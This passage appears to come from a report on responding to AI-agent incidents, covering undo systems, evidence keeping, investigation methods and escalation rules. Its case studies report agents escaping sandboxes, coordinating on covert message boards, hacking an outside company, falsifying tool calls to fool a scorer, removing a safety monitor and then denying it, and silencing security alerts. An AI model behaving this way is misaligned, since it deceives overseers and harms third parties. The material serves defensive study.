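The check in step 4 may reveal an action that nobody can undo. If the agent read 200 customer records at 10:10, cancelling the password prevents further access but doesn't make those records private again.

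### What a backup misses

The access key survived because it was never in the files that the programmer restored. Ordinary backups can miss several other things.

| What remains | Why restoring the files misses it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the agent wrote for itself or other agents | They may be in its long-term memory or on a shared server | Restore the memory to an earlier version and search the shared storage |
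| New accounts and access keys | They may belong to another service | List those created since the agent started, and remove any that nobody can explain |
| Running processes | They are in the computer's working memory | End them and check for scheduled tasks |
| Messages sent | The recipients have them | Send a correction |
| Copies held by third parties | The organisation doesn't control them | Ask for their deletion and cancel any passwords they contain |
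| Changes to the model's weights, if the agent was in training | Training saves the weights separately from the agent's files | Return to an earlier version of the model, or stop using it |

OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox and made an unauthorised submission to a public benchmark, revealing a new way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the leak, because other participants had already copied and used the method. Six successive record submissions, which reduced the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite the closed submission. One of the six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 during another company's test. The leak seems to have done no harm and may even have helped the other participants, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a customer list.

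OpenAI's clean-up in early July failed for a different reason. Agents had taken over a server that supplied software packages to research systems. Responders revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt the server, which erased the message board. But by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages there and had restored the board.

Erasing the messages had not changed the agents' tendency to look for ways to communicate. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced some of the model's attempts to probe its surroundings for ways to cheat. The responders were treating the takeover as an ordinary security problem, and had repaired the server without changing the model.

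Material left by one agent can also help another that had no part in the original incident, even after the first has stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. The next day, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the whole group of machines rather than just one server.

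Undoing changes to a model's weights means returning to a version saved before training rewarded the unwanted behaviour. If a training run costs $20,000 an hour, going back three days discards $1.44 million of computing. Deciding how far back to go may also be hard. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common as a training run went on, so there may have been no clear point at which the problem began. Any model built from the affected one may have inherited the behaviour, and OpenAI stopped work on those models too. On 29 July, after reporting that the whole family had been shut down, it found and shut down one more version that was still in use.

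Backups can also contain the agent's changes. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) notes that one of the three intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July went undetected for months. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a problem after 60, all its backups may include the agent's work. A backup that looks normal may also contain something dangerous. During the July incident, an agent placed its own software on OpenAI's package server under a trusted name, so that other jobs might run it later. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, but a backup made after that point would have included the software.

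A fast restoration can destroy the traces that responders need to find these leftovers. Copying the disk first preserves the traces, but a two-terabyte disk takes almost three hours to copy at 200 megabytes a second, and customers may be waiting. If the company can afford a second machine, it can disconnect the old one, leave it untouched, and restore the service on the new one right away. Because the responders haven't finished investigating, they may also restore a hidden problem, so the restored service should start with new passwords and no connection to the suspect agent.

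### Undo systems built for agents

Few agent systems can do much of this automatically. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it examined, or about 6%. Those 27 include systems that correct an agent's memory, systems that compensate for half-finished tasks and systems that undo effects on the outside world. The last group is the rarest, though the survey describes it as the most important.

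Patil and colleagues made an early case for undo in 2024. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read the code before it runs. Their system, GoEX, therefore carries out the agent's action and lets the user reverse it afterwards. For actions that can't be undone, it uses "damage confinement", limiting the agent's permissions so that a mistake can do only tolerable harm. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it.

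*POLAR* (2026) describes two newer systems that borrow from sagas. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans a task, then runs them in reverse order if the task fails. This is quicker to set up than having programmers write every compensating action, but a model that misunderstands an action may also misunderstand how to undo it. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions and has a separate agent undo them. *POLAR* objects that people can audit the rollback in these systems only after the actions have run. Another system, Planarian, restores local files from a snapshot and uses recorded compensating actions for remote changes. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this works only if those compensating actions exist and succeed.

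*ChronoMem* (2026) saves a new version of an agent's entire long-term memory (the notes it leaves for itself) each time the agent writes to it. A user can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier version. *ChronoMem* doesn't attempt to reverse effects on outside services.

The most detailed test is in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each time the agent makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the agent's context (the text it is working from) and the files in its working folder. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

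AgentRewind was tested on 82 engineering tasks with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Agents that carried on after an error completed 62.2% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. AgentRewind did better with both models, and also beat restarting the task and having another model check every action for safety. With GPT-5.4, agents with safety checks completed far fewer tasks than agents that simply carried on.

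These results are good evidence that rollback helps an agent recover from its own mistakes, but they provide little evidence about recovery from misconduct. The experiment measured completed tasks rather than harm undone, and AgentRewind can't reverse anything outside the working folder. It also lets the agent decide when to go back, how far, and what to remember. In the credential case, going back would remove the password from the settings file, but the agent could write the password in its note. After a serious flag, a person or a separate program should choose the checkpoint and check the note before the agent receives it.

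### Whether easy undo encourages careless permissions

If people know they can reverse an agent's mistakes, they may let it do more. This is partly the purpose of undo, since an agent that needs permission for every edit isn't very useful. But people may also become careless about actions they can't reverse.

Suppose a company's agents make 100 mistakes a year, at $1,000 each. An undo system reduces the cost of 90 of them to $50 each and doesn't affect the other 10, so the annual cost falls from $100,000 to $14,500. If the company then has its agents do more of the same kind of work, the number of mistakes could rise almost sevenfold before the saving disappeared. But if it also gives them access to payments and customer data, nine additional irreversible mistakes at $10,000 each would cost more than the undo system saves.

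An incident in July 2025 illustrates why an agent needs restricted permissions as well as a way to undo its actions. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it recovered the data. Although the rollback had worked, Replit began separating the databases that agents use for development from the ones that customers rely on.

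Lemkin's experience is also a reason not to rely on an agent's claims about whether its actions are reversible. People should test a restoration before they grant the permission, and keep the backups where the agent can't delete them.

The objection is therefore strongest when someone uses a narrow undo system to justify broad permissions. Good version history is a reason to let a coding agent edit the project's files freely, but not to leave another service's password among them. Patil and colleagues suggest giving the model a stand-in for each real credential, so that it never sees the secret. If the coding agent then copied whatever it found into the test's settings, restoring the file would be enough.

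## Gathering and keeping evidence

Responders have to decide which evidence to save before repairs destroy it. They may need it to learn what happened, why the agent did it, and whether it will happen again. They may also need it to convince people who weren't there, such as the owner of a service that the agent entered. Each purpose requires different records.

| Purpose | Most useful records | In the credential case |
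|---|---|---|
| Establish what happened | Logs from systems the agent couldn't change | The other service's login records show when somebody used the password |
| Explain why | The instructions, everything the agent read, and its visible reasoning | The words "use the test account" in the request would suggest a misunderstanding |
| Find out whether it will recur | The exact model version and a copy of the environment | Investigators give the same model the same task 200 times and count how often it copies the password |
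| Convince others | Unaltered copies, and a record of who handled them | The owner of the other service compares the copies with its own logs |

Records that are useful for one purpose may be useless for another. For example, a network log can show that the agent logged in at 10:10, but not whether it thought it had permission.

### What to save first

Preserving evidence is one of the ten practices in the US guidance of October 2026. According to National Law Review, organisations should preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), environments, sandbox and network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls, as far as they are needed for the investigation. The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant, and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's tool calls and reasoning. Rejected actions show how persistent the agent was, but they are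 easy to leave out because they did no harm.

It makes sense to start with whatever will disappear soonest:

1. The running machine. Active programs and open connections vanish when someone switches it off, so responders should first take a snapshot that includes its memory.
2. The sandbox's files. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. This limits what an agent can leave behind, but software may delete the sandbox as soon as the run ends.
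3. The agent's transcript, with every instruction, tool call and result, and any visible reasoning. The instructions include those that the developer supplied and the user never saw.
4. Logs held elsewhere, such as the other service's login records. Their owner may keep them for only a few days.
5. The exact model version, its settings and the scaffolding. A product name isn't enough, because a developer may update the model without changing the name.
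6. The monitor's alert and any human decisions, including what the reviewer could see at the time.

Gathering evidence should not delay cancelling the password, which stops further use and destroys few traces. Investigators should then work on copies and leave the originals alone. Courts and outside reviewers may expect a chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence and what they did with it. NIST's *Incident Response* lists several official guides to handling evidence.

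The agent must not be able to edit the records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can change an entry once it is saved. Write-once storage doesn't help if the agent falsifies an entry before the system saves it, so investigators also need a second record from a different source, such as a network gateway's log.

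Keeping everything is expensive. After several US agencies found that they lacked the logs to investigate the SolarWinds hacking campaign, the government told agencies in 2021 to keep many more logs. By May 2026, the White House budget office had concluded that storing vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). CISA now separates data that analysts must be able to search immediately, data that can go into cheaper storage, and evidence that nobody may alter. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) gives the federal baseline as six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable logs.

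If the company with a million sessions a day stores 2 megabytes for each, it will accumulate 2 terabytes a day, or 730 terabytes a year. Keeping only the 1,009 flagged sessions would take about 2 gigabytes a day, but would lose the one serious case the monitor missed. A reasonable compromise is to keep all sessions in cheap storage for a year and put unalterable copies of the flagged ones somewhere safer.

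Old records were useful in July 2026, when Anthropic searched its past tests after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. thezvi reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the search uncovered the three intrusions by Claude models, and that a sandbox had been open to the internet 141,006 times by mistake.

Transcripts can also contain customers' data and live passwords, so each saved copy adds risk. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these records with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident.

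### Stopping the agent or watching it longer

Computer-security teams have long disagreed about whether to cut off an intruder at once or observe first. Those who favour observing argue that a quick response may deal with only the part of the intrusion the team has seen. If responders stop one agent immediately, they may not learn which other agents read its messages or how it got out. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't see why an AI system acted may fail to grasp how far an incident extends, and suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Watching for an hour might avoid pausing hundreds of harmless agents.

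The main argument against leaving the agent running is that the harm continues, and an agent can do a lot in an hour. The agent can also damage the evidence. OpenAI copied the July agents' message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the server by the 19th. Wijk and colleagues, who later investigated the attack, thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. An organisation that knowingly leaves its agent running inside someone else's system will also have trouble explaining that to the system's owner.

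The case for watching an agent before stopping it is weaker than the case for watching a human intruder in ordinary computer security. Watching an intruder may be the only chance to learn how the person works, but a developer still has the model after stopping an agent and can run it again in a sealed copy of the environment. However, a group of several hundred agents is much harder to recreate than one.

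Responders can often contain the problem without losing the evidence. In May 2026, CISA discovered that a public code repository contained keys to its own cloud systems. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* that the agency removed the repository from view, preserved a copy for investigation, took its development environment offline and reset the credentials. The equivalent for an agent is to cut its network connection, take a snapshot and study the snapshot. If a team keeps watching a live agent, it should do so only where the agent can't affect anyone else, with a fixed time limit and someone ready to stop it. Once an agent has reached a real outside system, stopping it should come first.

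### Testing rival explanations

In the credential case, even a complete transcript may fit several explanations, from a misread instruction to a lasting intent to work against the operator. Investigators can tell these apart by rerunning the task and changing one feature at a time.

Suppose the agent copies the password in 40 of 200 reruns of the original task, or 20%.

| Change to the task | If copying becomes rare | If it stays near 20% |
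|---|---|---|
| State that the agent may use only the test database's password | The agent probably misread the request | It breaks the rule even when the rule is clear |
| Supply a test database that works | It took the password because it was stuck | It may want the password for something else |
| Remove a suspicious project file | Text in the file probably prompted the copying | The cause is elsewhere |
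| Tell the agent that nobody will score the result | It was probably trying to get a pass | The score was probably not the reason |
| Remove signs that the task is a test | It may have treated the password as part of an exercise | It is willing to do this in what looks like real work |

Copying could also become more common in the last version, which would suggest that the agent behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, and that ordinary tests underestimate the problem. OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express.

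An agent's belief about its situation can be hard to establish even with a full record. In Anthropic's three cases, the models started out thinking that the companies they attacked were part of the test. One model realised that its target was real and stopped. thezvi writes that the other two failed to realise this, probably through rationalisation, but according to a heading in the same post, one of them did realise it and continued. The difference matters because better labelling of targets might fix a mistake but would do little to stop a model that knew its target was real.

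Small experiments can easily mislead. If clearer instructions cut the rate of the flagged action from 20% to 10%, a comparison of 200 runs with 200 would usually reveal the difference. With 20 runs of each version, the expected result is 4 runs with the action against 2, a difference that could well be chance. Rare behaviour needs far more runs. If an action occurs once in 1,000 attempts on average, an investigator needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

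Investigators can also give the same task to different versions of the model. If an early checkpoint copies the password in 2% of runs and a later one in 20%, something in the training between them is a likely cause of the increase. This is one reason to keep intermediate checkpoints, which a developer might otherwise delete to save space.

Changing one feature at a time will miss causes that work only in combination. The July agents had impossible tasks, a way to communicate, and in some cases enough budget to run for days. A single agent with an impossible task might have given up, and a group with solvable tasks might have had little reason to cheat. To find out whether the combination mattered, investigators would have to test the features together as well as separately.

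When OpenAI ran its July records through its newer monitors, it was replaying actions that the agents had already taken. Such a replay can also show whether a monitor would have raised an alert, but not what the agents would have done after a block. To learn that, someone has to run the model again, and it may do something different each time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop named this variability as an obstacle to forensic work. A rerun also can't use a flaw that the victim has since repaired, and a mock-up of the victim's system may look artificial enough for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

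### The METR and Redwood investigation

The most detailed outside inquiry so far examined the July attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

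Wijk and colleagues received their evidence in stages. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They substantially revised their findings after both return visits. A report based on the first visit alone would have been much less reliable, because a sample chosen for signs of an intrusion can't show much about what the other agents were doing.

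The investigators checked the two sources against each other. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that produced each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

To study motives, the team had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the test's scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. The categories overlap, and the team had no time to check them carefully. For about 60% of the agents, the scorer was the main motive.

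Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The findings on altered records matter most for future investigations. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran, or showed a false result. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Like OpenAI, they concluded that the falsifications were aimed at the scorer rather than people, and they found no sign that any agent had managed to rewrite earlier entries. But the search missed some falsified calls, including those of the agent that started the board, and more skilful falsification would have been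 harder to find.

The estimated share of agents interested in tampering depended on the definition. A strict search found at least 20%, while earlier, looser searches found about 50%.

The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). A person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 working years. The analysis used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, but the investigators took no payment.

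Sol was one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, Sol suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

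This is a serious weakness in the findings on deception, which depended on Sol to recognise deceptive behaviour. The message counts and timeline are safer because other records can confirm them. Under the US guidance, published seven weeks later, people should verify key facts, and models from outside the original model's family should cross-check the analysis, National Law Review reports. CISA's logging guide likewise treats AI output as derived data rather than an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security. An investigator can use a model to find important passages among millions of words, but should read them before relying on them.

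OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and it is to their credit that they disclosed this pressure, but readers still have to rely on their account of what is missing.

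A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at around 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Without that interruption, the attack might have gone much further.

### Finding the root cause

The investigators could explain what the agents were trying to do much better than how they had come to behave that way. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The team also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented reruns that could have tested the team's explanations.

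METR had called for deeper inquiries shortly before this one began. It wants companies to keep a systematic record of incidents and to investigate the root causes of the worst, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it in depth. The Decoder describes the access they would need:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
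- complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data, for example to see how often similar incidents had occurred there

Researchers could investigate even more deeply with ablation, which means leaving out part of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If a model trained without the tasks that rewarded cheating no longer tries to cheat, those tasks were probably a cause. This is the most direct test available, but it can mean repeating expensive training. Because a full investigation could take months, METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

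The 44 incidents in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 support the case for a systematic record. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and non-public information for the report. The incidents show that the July attack was not an isolated lapse by one company, but they can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many incidents went unrecorded or how many sessions the 44 came from.

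Bringing in outsiders risks exposing dangerous models and trade secrets. A company can reduce that risk by having them work on its premises, as OpenAI did. It has less justification for deciding alone which questions they may ask, since it has an interest in the answers.

### What an agent's own account is worth

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from a user's code. The Vanguard USA, citing The Verge, reports that the agent was following a reference example that had no monitor, and took this as a reason to remove the user's. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitoring, the agent said no, which Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called a lie.

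Anyone can prove the monitor's removal without the agent's cooperation by comparing the code before and after. The agent's denial is harder to interpret. It may have been protecting its access, trying to please the user, or answering carelessly about its own work. Investigators could rerun the conversation with the agent having deleted something harmless instead of the monitor. If it falsely denied those deletions too, its reports about its work would be unreliable in general. If it denied only removing monitors, the denial would be much more worrying.

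Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is usually better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. Many of the July agents planned openly in their reasoning to falsify their tool calls, apparently without expecting the scorer to read it. OpenAI calls how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions "monitorability". To preserve it, the company recommends never showing the reasoning to automated graders during training, because a model that could lose points for admitting that it cheated might learn to stop admitting it.

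An admission in the agent's reasoning is also stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that an agent cheated deliberately, and that an agent cheating deliberately would write down its intention 60% of the time. If they find such a statement, they can be nearly certain the cheating was deliberate, but if they find none, the chance falls only to 29%.

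In OpenAI's second October case, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent silenced automatic Slack alerts to the company's security team. It justified this by citing an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages to OpenAI's team. The agent may have honestly misread the instruction or used it as an excuse, and its explanation would be the same either way. Rerunning the task without the instruction would help to show which it was, because an agent that had merely misread it should then leave the alerts on. OpenAI says it is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring and use motivated reasoning to do so.

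## Who may stop an agent, and plans fixed in advance

Investigators may need weeks to explain what an agent did, but somebody has to decide within minutes whether to stop it. Escalation authority is the power to make that decision or to take it over from someone else. An organisation needs to settle in advance who may stop an agent, whom they must tell, who may restart it, and what happens if nobody decides.

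### Who stops and who restarts

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives a sample division of roles for taking a model offline. An engineer takes the model offline, and an incident commander is accountable for the decision. The commander consults the legal team and informs the communications team. But consulting a lawyer at night could take an hour, so the commander should be free to stop the model first and consult afterwards. The sample also assigns nobody to put the model back online.

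Organisations often give different people the power to stop and the power to restart, because an unnecessary stop wastes time while a premature restart can repeat the incident. Suppose three people watch a training run and judge it independently, and each would recognise a serious problem 60% of the time. If any of them may stop the run, the chance of a stop is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three have to agree, it falls to 0.6³, or about 22%. Requiring agreement is safer for a restart. If each would approve an unsafe restart 20% of the time, all three would do so 0.8% of the time.

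These figures assume the three people judge independently, but colleagues who share an office and a deadline may not. Letting any one of them stop a run also causes more unnecessary stops. If each person would wrongly stop 5% of safe runs, the three together would stop about 14% of them.

Conflicts of interest are another reason to separate the power to stop an agent from the power to restart it. The research team usually wants to resume its run, and whoever ordered the stop may not want to admit that it was unnecessary. The Vanguard USA reports that, under US guidance from October 2026, operators should start or resume agents only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The agencies that issued the guidance set no such condition on stopping agents, and they want some stops to be automatic.

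Containing an agent can cost the business money, which complicates this arrangement. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) describes Amazon Web Services customers who improvise during an incident and do more damage than the attacker, for example by shutting down an agent whose half-finished work other systems depend on. Saul, who manages the company's incident team, recommends a decision tree for each part of an AI system. The tree lists the ways to contain that part, what each would cost the business, and who has the authority to accept that cost.

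The most senior people, who must then authorize the most expensive stops, may be the hardest to reach. A company can avoid this problem by letting the on-call engineer order any stop immediately and giving a senior manager two hours to confirm or lift it. If a run costs $20,000 an hour, a mistaken stop would cost about $40,000 over those two hours. If the manager doesn't answer, the run stays stopped, so the company has a good reason to keep a manager reachable.

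Saul also calls for every account, key and token that an AI system uses to have a human owner and a tested way to cancel it. In the credential case, the programmer can stop the coding agent but probably can't cancel the other service's password. The plan should name a deputy for the person who can, because if that person is asleep and nobody else can cancel the password, it will keep working until morning.

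The default matters most when people miss calls or wait for one another. OpenAI is building software to end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. An automatic shutdown failed on 20 September, and this software would not have helped, because someone had acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The default should depend on whether anyone has recorded a decision, rather than answered the page.

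### How OpenAI missed the early warnings

Several people at OpenAI noticed the problems that led to the Hugging Face attack, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. The problems began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. On 8 May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run needed files from the internet, which it had no permission to access. It tried to reach the internet through the internal server that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

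On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own, which created the first message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Staff then had three chances to recognise the problem.

| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know what the team had seen |
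| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents scanning the network, exchanging messages and using the server to reach other systems | The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of the server, which had crashed the day before | The responders took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about |

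OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, about six weeks after the first warning.

The work on 5 July was reasonable for an ordinary break-in, and OpenAI told the software's developer the next day about the flaw that agents had used. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The internal team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it only eight days earlier.

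Someone who had put the three observations together would have seen that agents in separate training runs and tests had been doing similar things for six weeks. Repairing one server was unlikely to end this behavior. That person might still have restarted the tests, but would have had to explain why the agents wouldn't look for another route.

Staff may also have been unsure which team should handle the problem. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Agents that take over their own developer's server fit both categories, so a security team and a safety team could each leave the case to the other. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour may need specialists from several teams.

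OpenAI also admits that weak escalation contributed to the incident and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The evidence about the May warning comes from OpenAI itself. The outside inquiry by Wijk and colleagues covered 26 June to 13 July, so it did not examine what went wrong with that warning.

OpenAI says it has since set clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers automatically. In August, OpenAI was developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. For training runs, OpenAI will contain the behaviour immediately, correct it during the run, or deal with it before the next run, depending on its severity.

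The list would cover all three warnings, which is unsurprising since OpenAI wrote it afterwards. It would have helped the May team in particular, because they could have reported what they had seen without first understanding the whole problem.

### The 30-minute rule

The most specific change, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, is a 30-minute limit for clearing the most severe alerts, those for likely violations of a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within that time that the alert is false, they must pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a separate 30-minute target for issuing the alert after the system detects something concerning. An agent could therefore work for an hour after detection even if both limits are met.

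Under this rule, someone who wants to continue a run has to show that nothing is wrong. Ordinarily, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to stop it. The change affects cases where nobody can settle in time whether something is wrong.

Suppose a company receives 100 of these alerts in a year, of which 10 are real. Within 30 minutes, responders can prove that 4 are real and 60 are false, which leaves 6 real alerts and 30 false ones unsettled. A company that requires proof before stopping a run lets all 36 continue, while one that follows OpenAI's rule pauses them all. If each pause costs $40,000, the 30 unnecessary ones cost $1.2 million. The rule is worth following if pausing the 6 real ones saves an average of more than $200,000 each, after subtracting the cost of those pauses.

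The 30-minute rule also gives the team that wants to continue a strong reason to hand over its logs quickly, and to write down before the run what the agents are allowed to do. If stopping the run required proof of harm, the team could gain time by handing over the logs slowly.

The rule's effect depends on what counts as a false positive. On 27 June, responders confirmed that agents were scanning the network, so the alert was correct. But they could still have cleared it as a false positive if they considered scanning acceptable in a hacking test. To prevent this, each run needs a written boundary, so that responders can judge the activity against it rather than against their own idea of normal behaviour.

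The commitment is also looser than it appears. OpenAI's technical report gives responders to the most severe alerts "the option to end the relevant experiments". The run on 20 September continued for about two hours past the limit. In the long term, OpenAI aims to have software shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

### Why decide before an incident

If a company leaves its managers to decide during an incident, without a plan fixed in advance, even careful managers may decide to continue the run. They can calculate exactly what a pause would cost, while the harm it would prevent may never happen. The evidence is incomplete, people with a stake in the run interpret it differently, and rival companies are still training their models.

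Economists call a closely related problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when people make it but not when they have to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People expect this, so they build. Even a well-informed and well-intentioned government would do better here with a rule it couldn't abandon.

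The same thing could happen with agents. Suppose a research team can spend $1 million on better isolation for a risky test, which would cut the chance of a serious escape from 30% to 5%. If an escape leads to a two-week pause that costs the team $5 million, isolation saves an average of $1.25 million, so the team pays for it. But if the team expects managers to waive the pause, isolation saves it nothing, so it doesn't buy it and the chance of an escape stays at 30%. If an escape then happens, the managers waive the pause because it would cost $5 million and the harm is already done.

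The comparison is imperfect because a pause also prevents further harm, so managers have some reason to go through with it. Time inconsistency is therefore a stronger argument for committing to long pauses, which are partly meant to make teams more careful, than for committing to the first hour of containment. A better argument for a rule covering that first hour is that it saves time.

Medical researchers have long set rules in advance for when to stop a trial. If they check a trial's results five times and allow the usual 5% chance of a false finding each time, the overall chance rises to about 14%. A method that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979 sets a separate threshold for each check before the trial starts. Stopping at the first check requires overwhelming evidence, while the threshold at the last check is only slightly stricter than the usual standard.

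In a clinical trial, an independent committee usually sees the results while the people running the trial do not. The Women's Health Initiative tested combined hormone therapy in a trial of 16,608 women. In 2002, the trial's committee recommended stopping it after about five of its planned eight and a half years because breast cancer cases had crossed a boundary that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers had required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

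An AI developer can copy the independent committee and the lower standard of evidence for harm. The statistics are harder to copy, because a trial compares hundreds of similar events and a developer may have only one strange incident. When trial results cross a boundary, the committee members also consider everything else they know before making a recommendation. This is a good way to decide on a pause of several weeks, but it is much too slow for the first 30 minutes.

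### How fixed rules can fail

Rules written after an incident tend to be specific to that incident. A stopping rule that listed the routes OpenAI closed in early July would have missed another that agents found by 8 July. As with blocking, a rule is better if it describes the result, such as a connection from a sealed environment to the internet.

Even a well-written list will be incomplete, so on-call staff need permission to stop a run when they see something alarming that isn't on it. They also need assurance that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake.

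Staff may also rate incidents as less severe than they are. If one severity level requires a two-week pause and the level below requires only a note in a log, people have a strong incentive to choose the lower level in borderline cases, and may do so without consciously lying. A smaller gap between the required responses would reduce the incentive, as would having someone outside the project assign the rating.

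A company can also check old ratings. If 10% of its low ratings are wrong, a random sample of 50 low ratings has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong one. The check only works if the person doing it can see the original evidence, because a summary by the project's own staff may repeat their mistake.

A company can also rewrite its own rules, which is the hardest problem to solve from the inside. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if it could not provide adequate safeguards. It weakened that promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

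Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would be less able to do safety research. It also argued that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has become dangerous, and that a company would struggle to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

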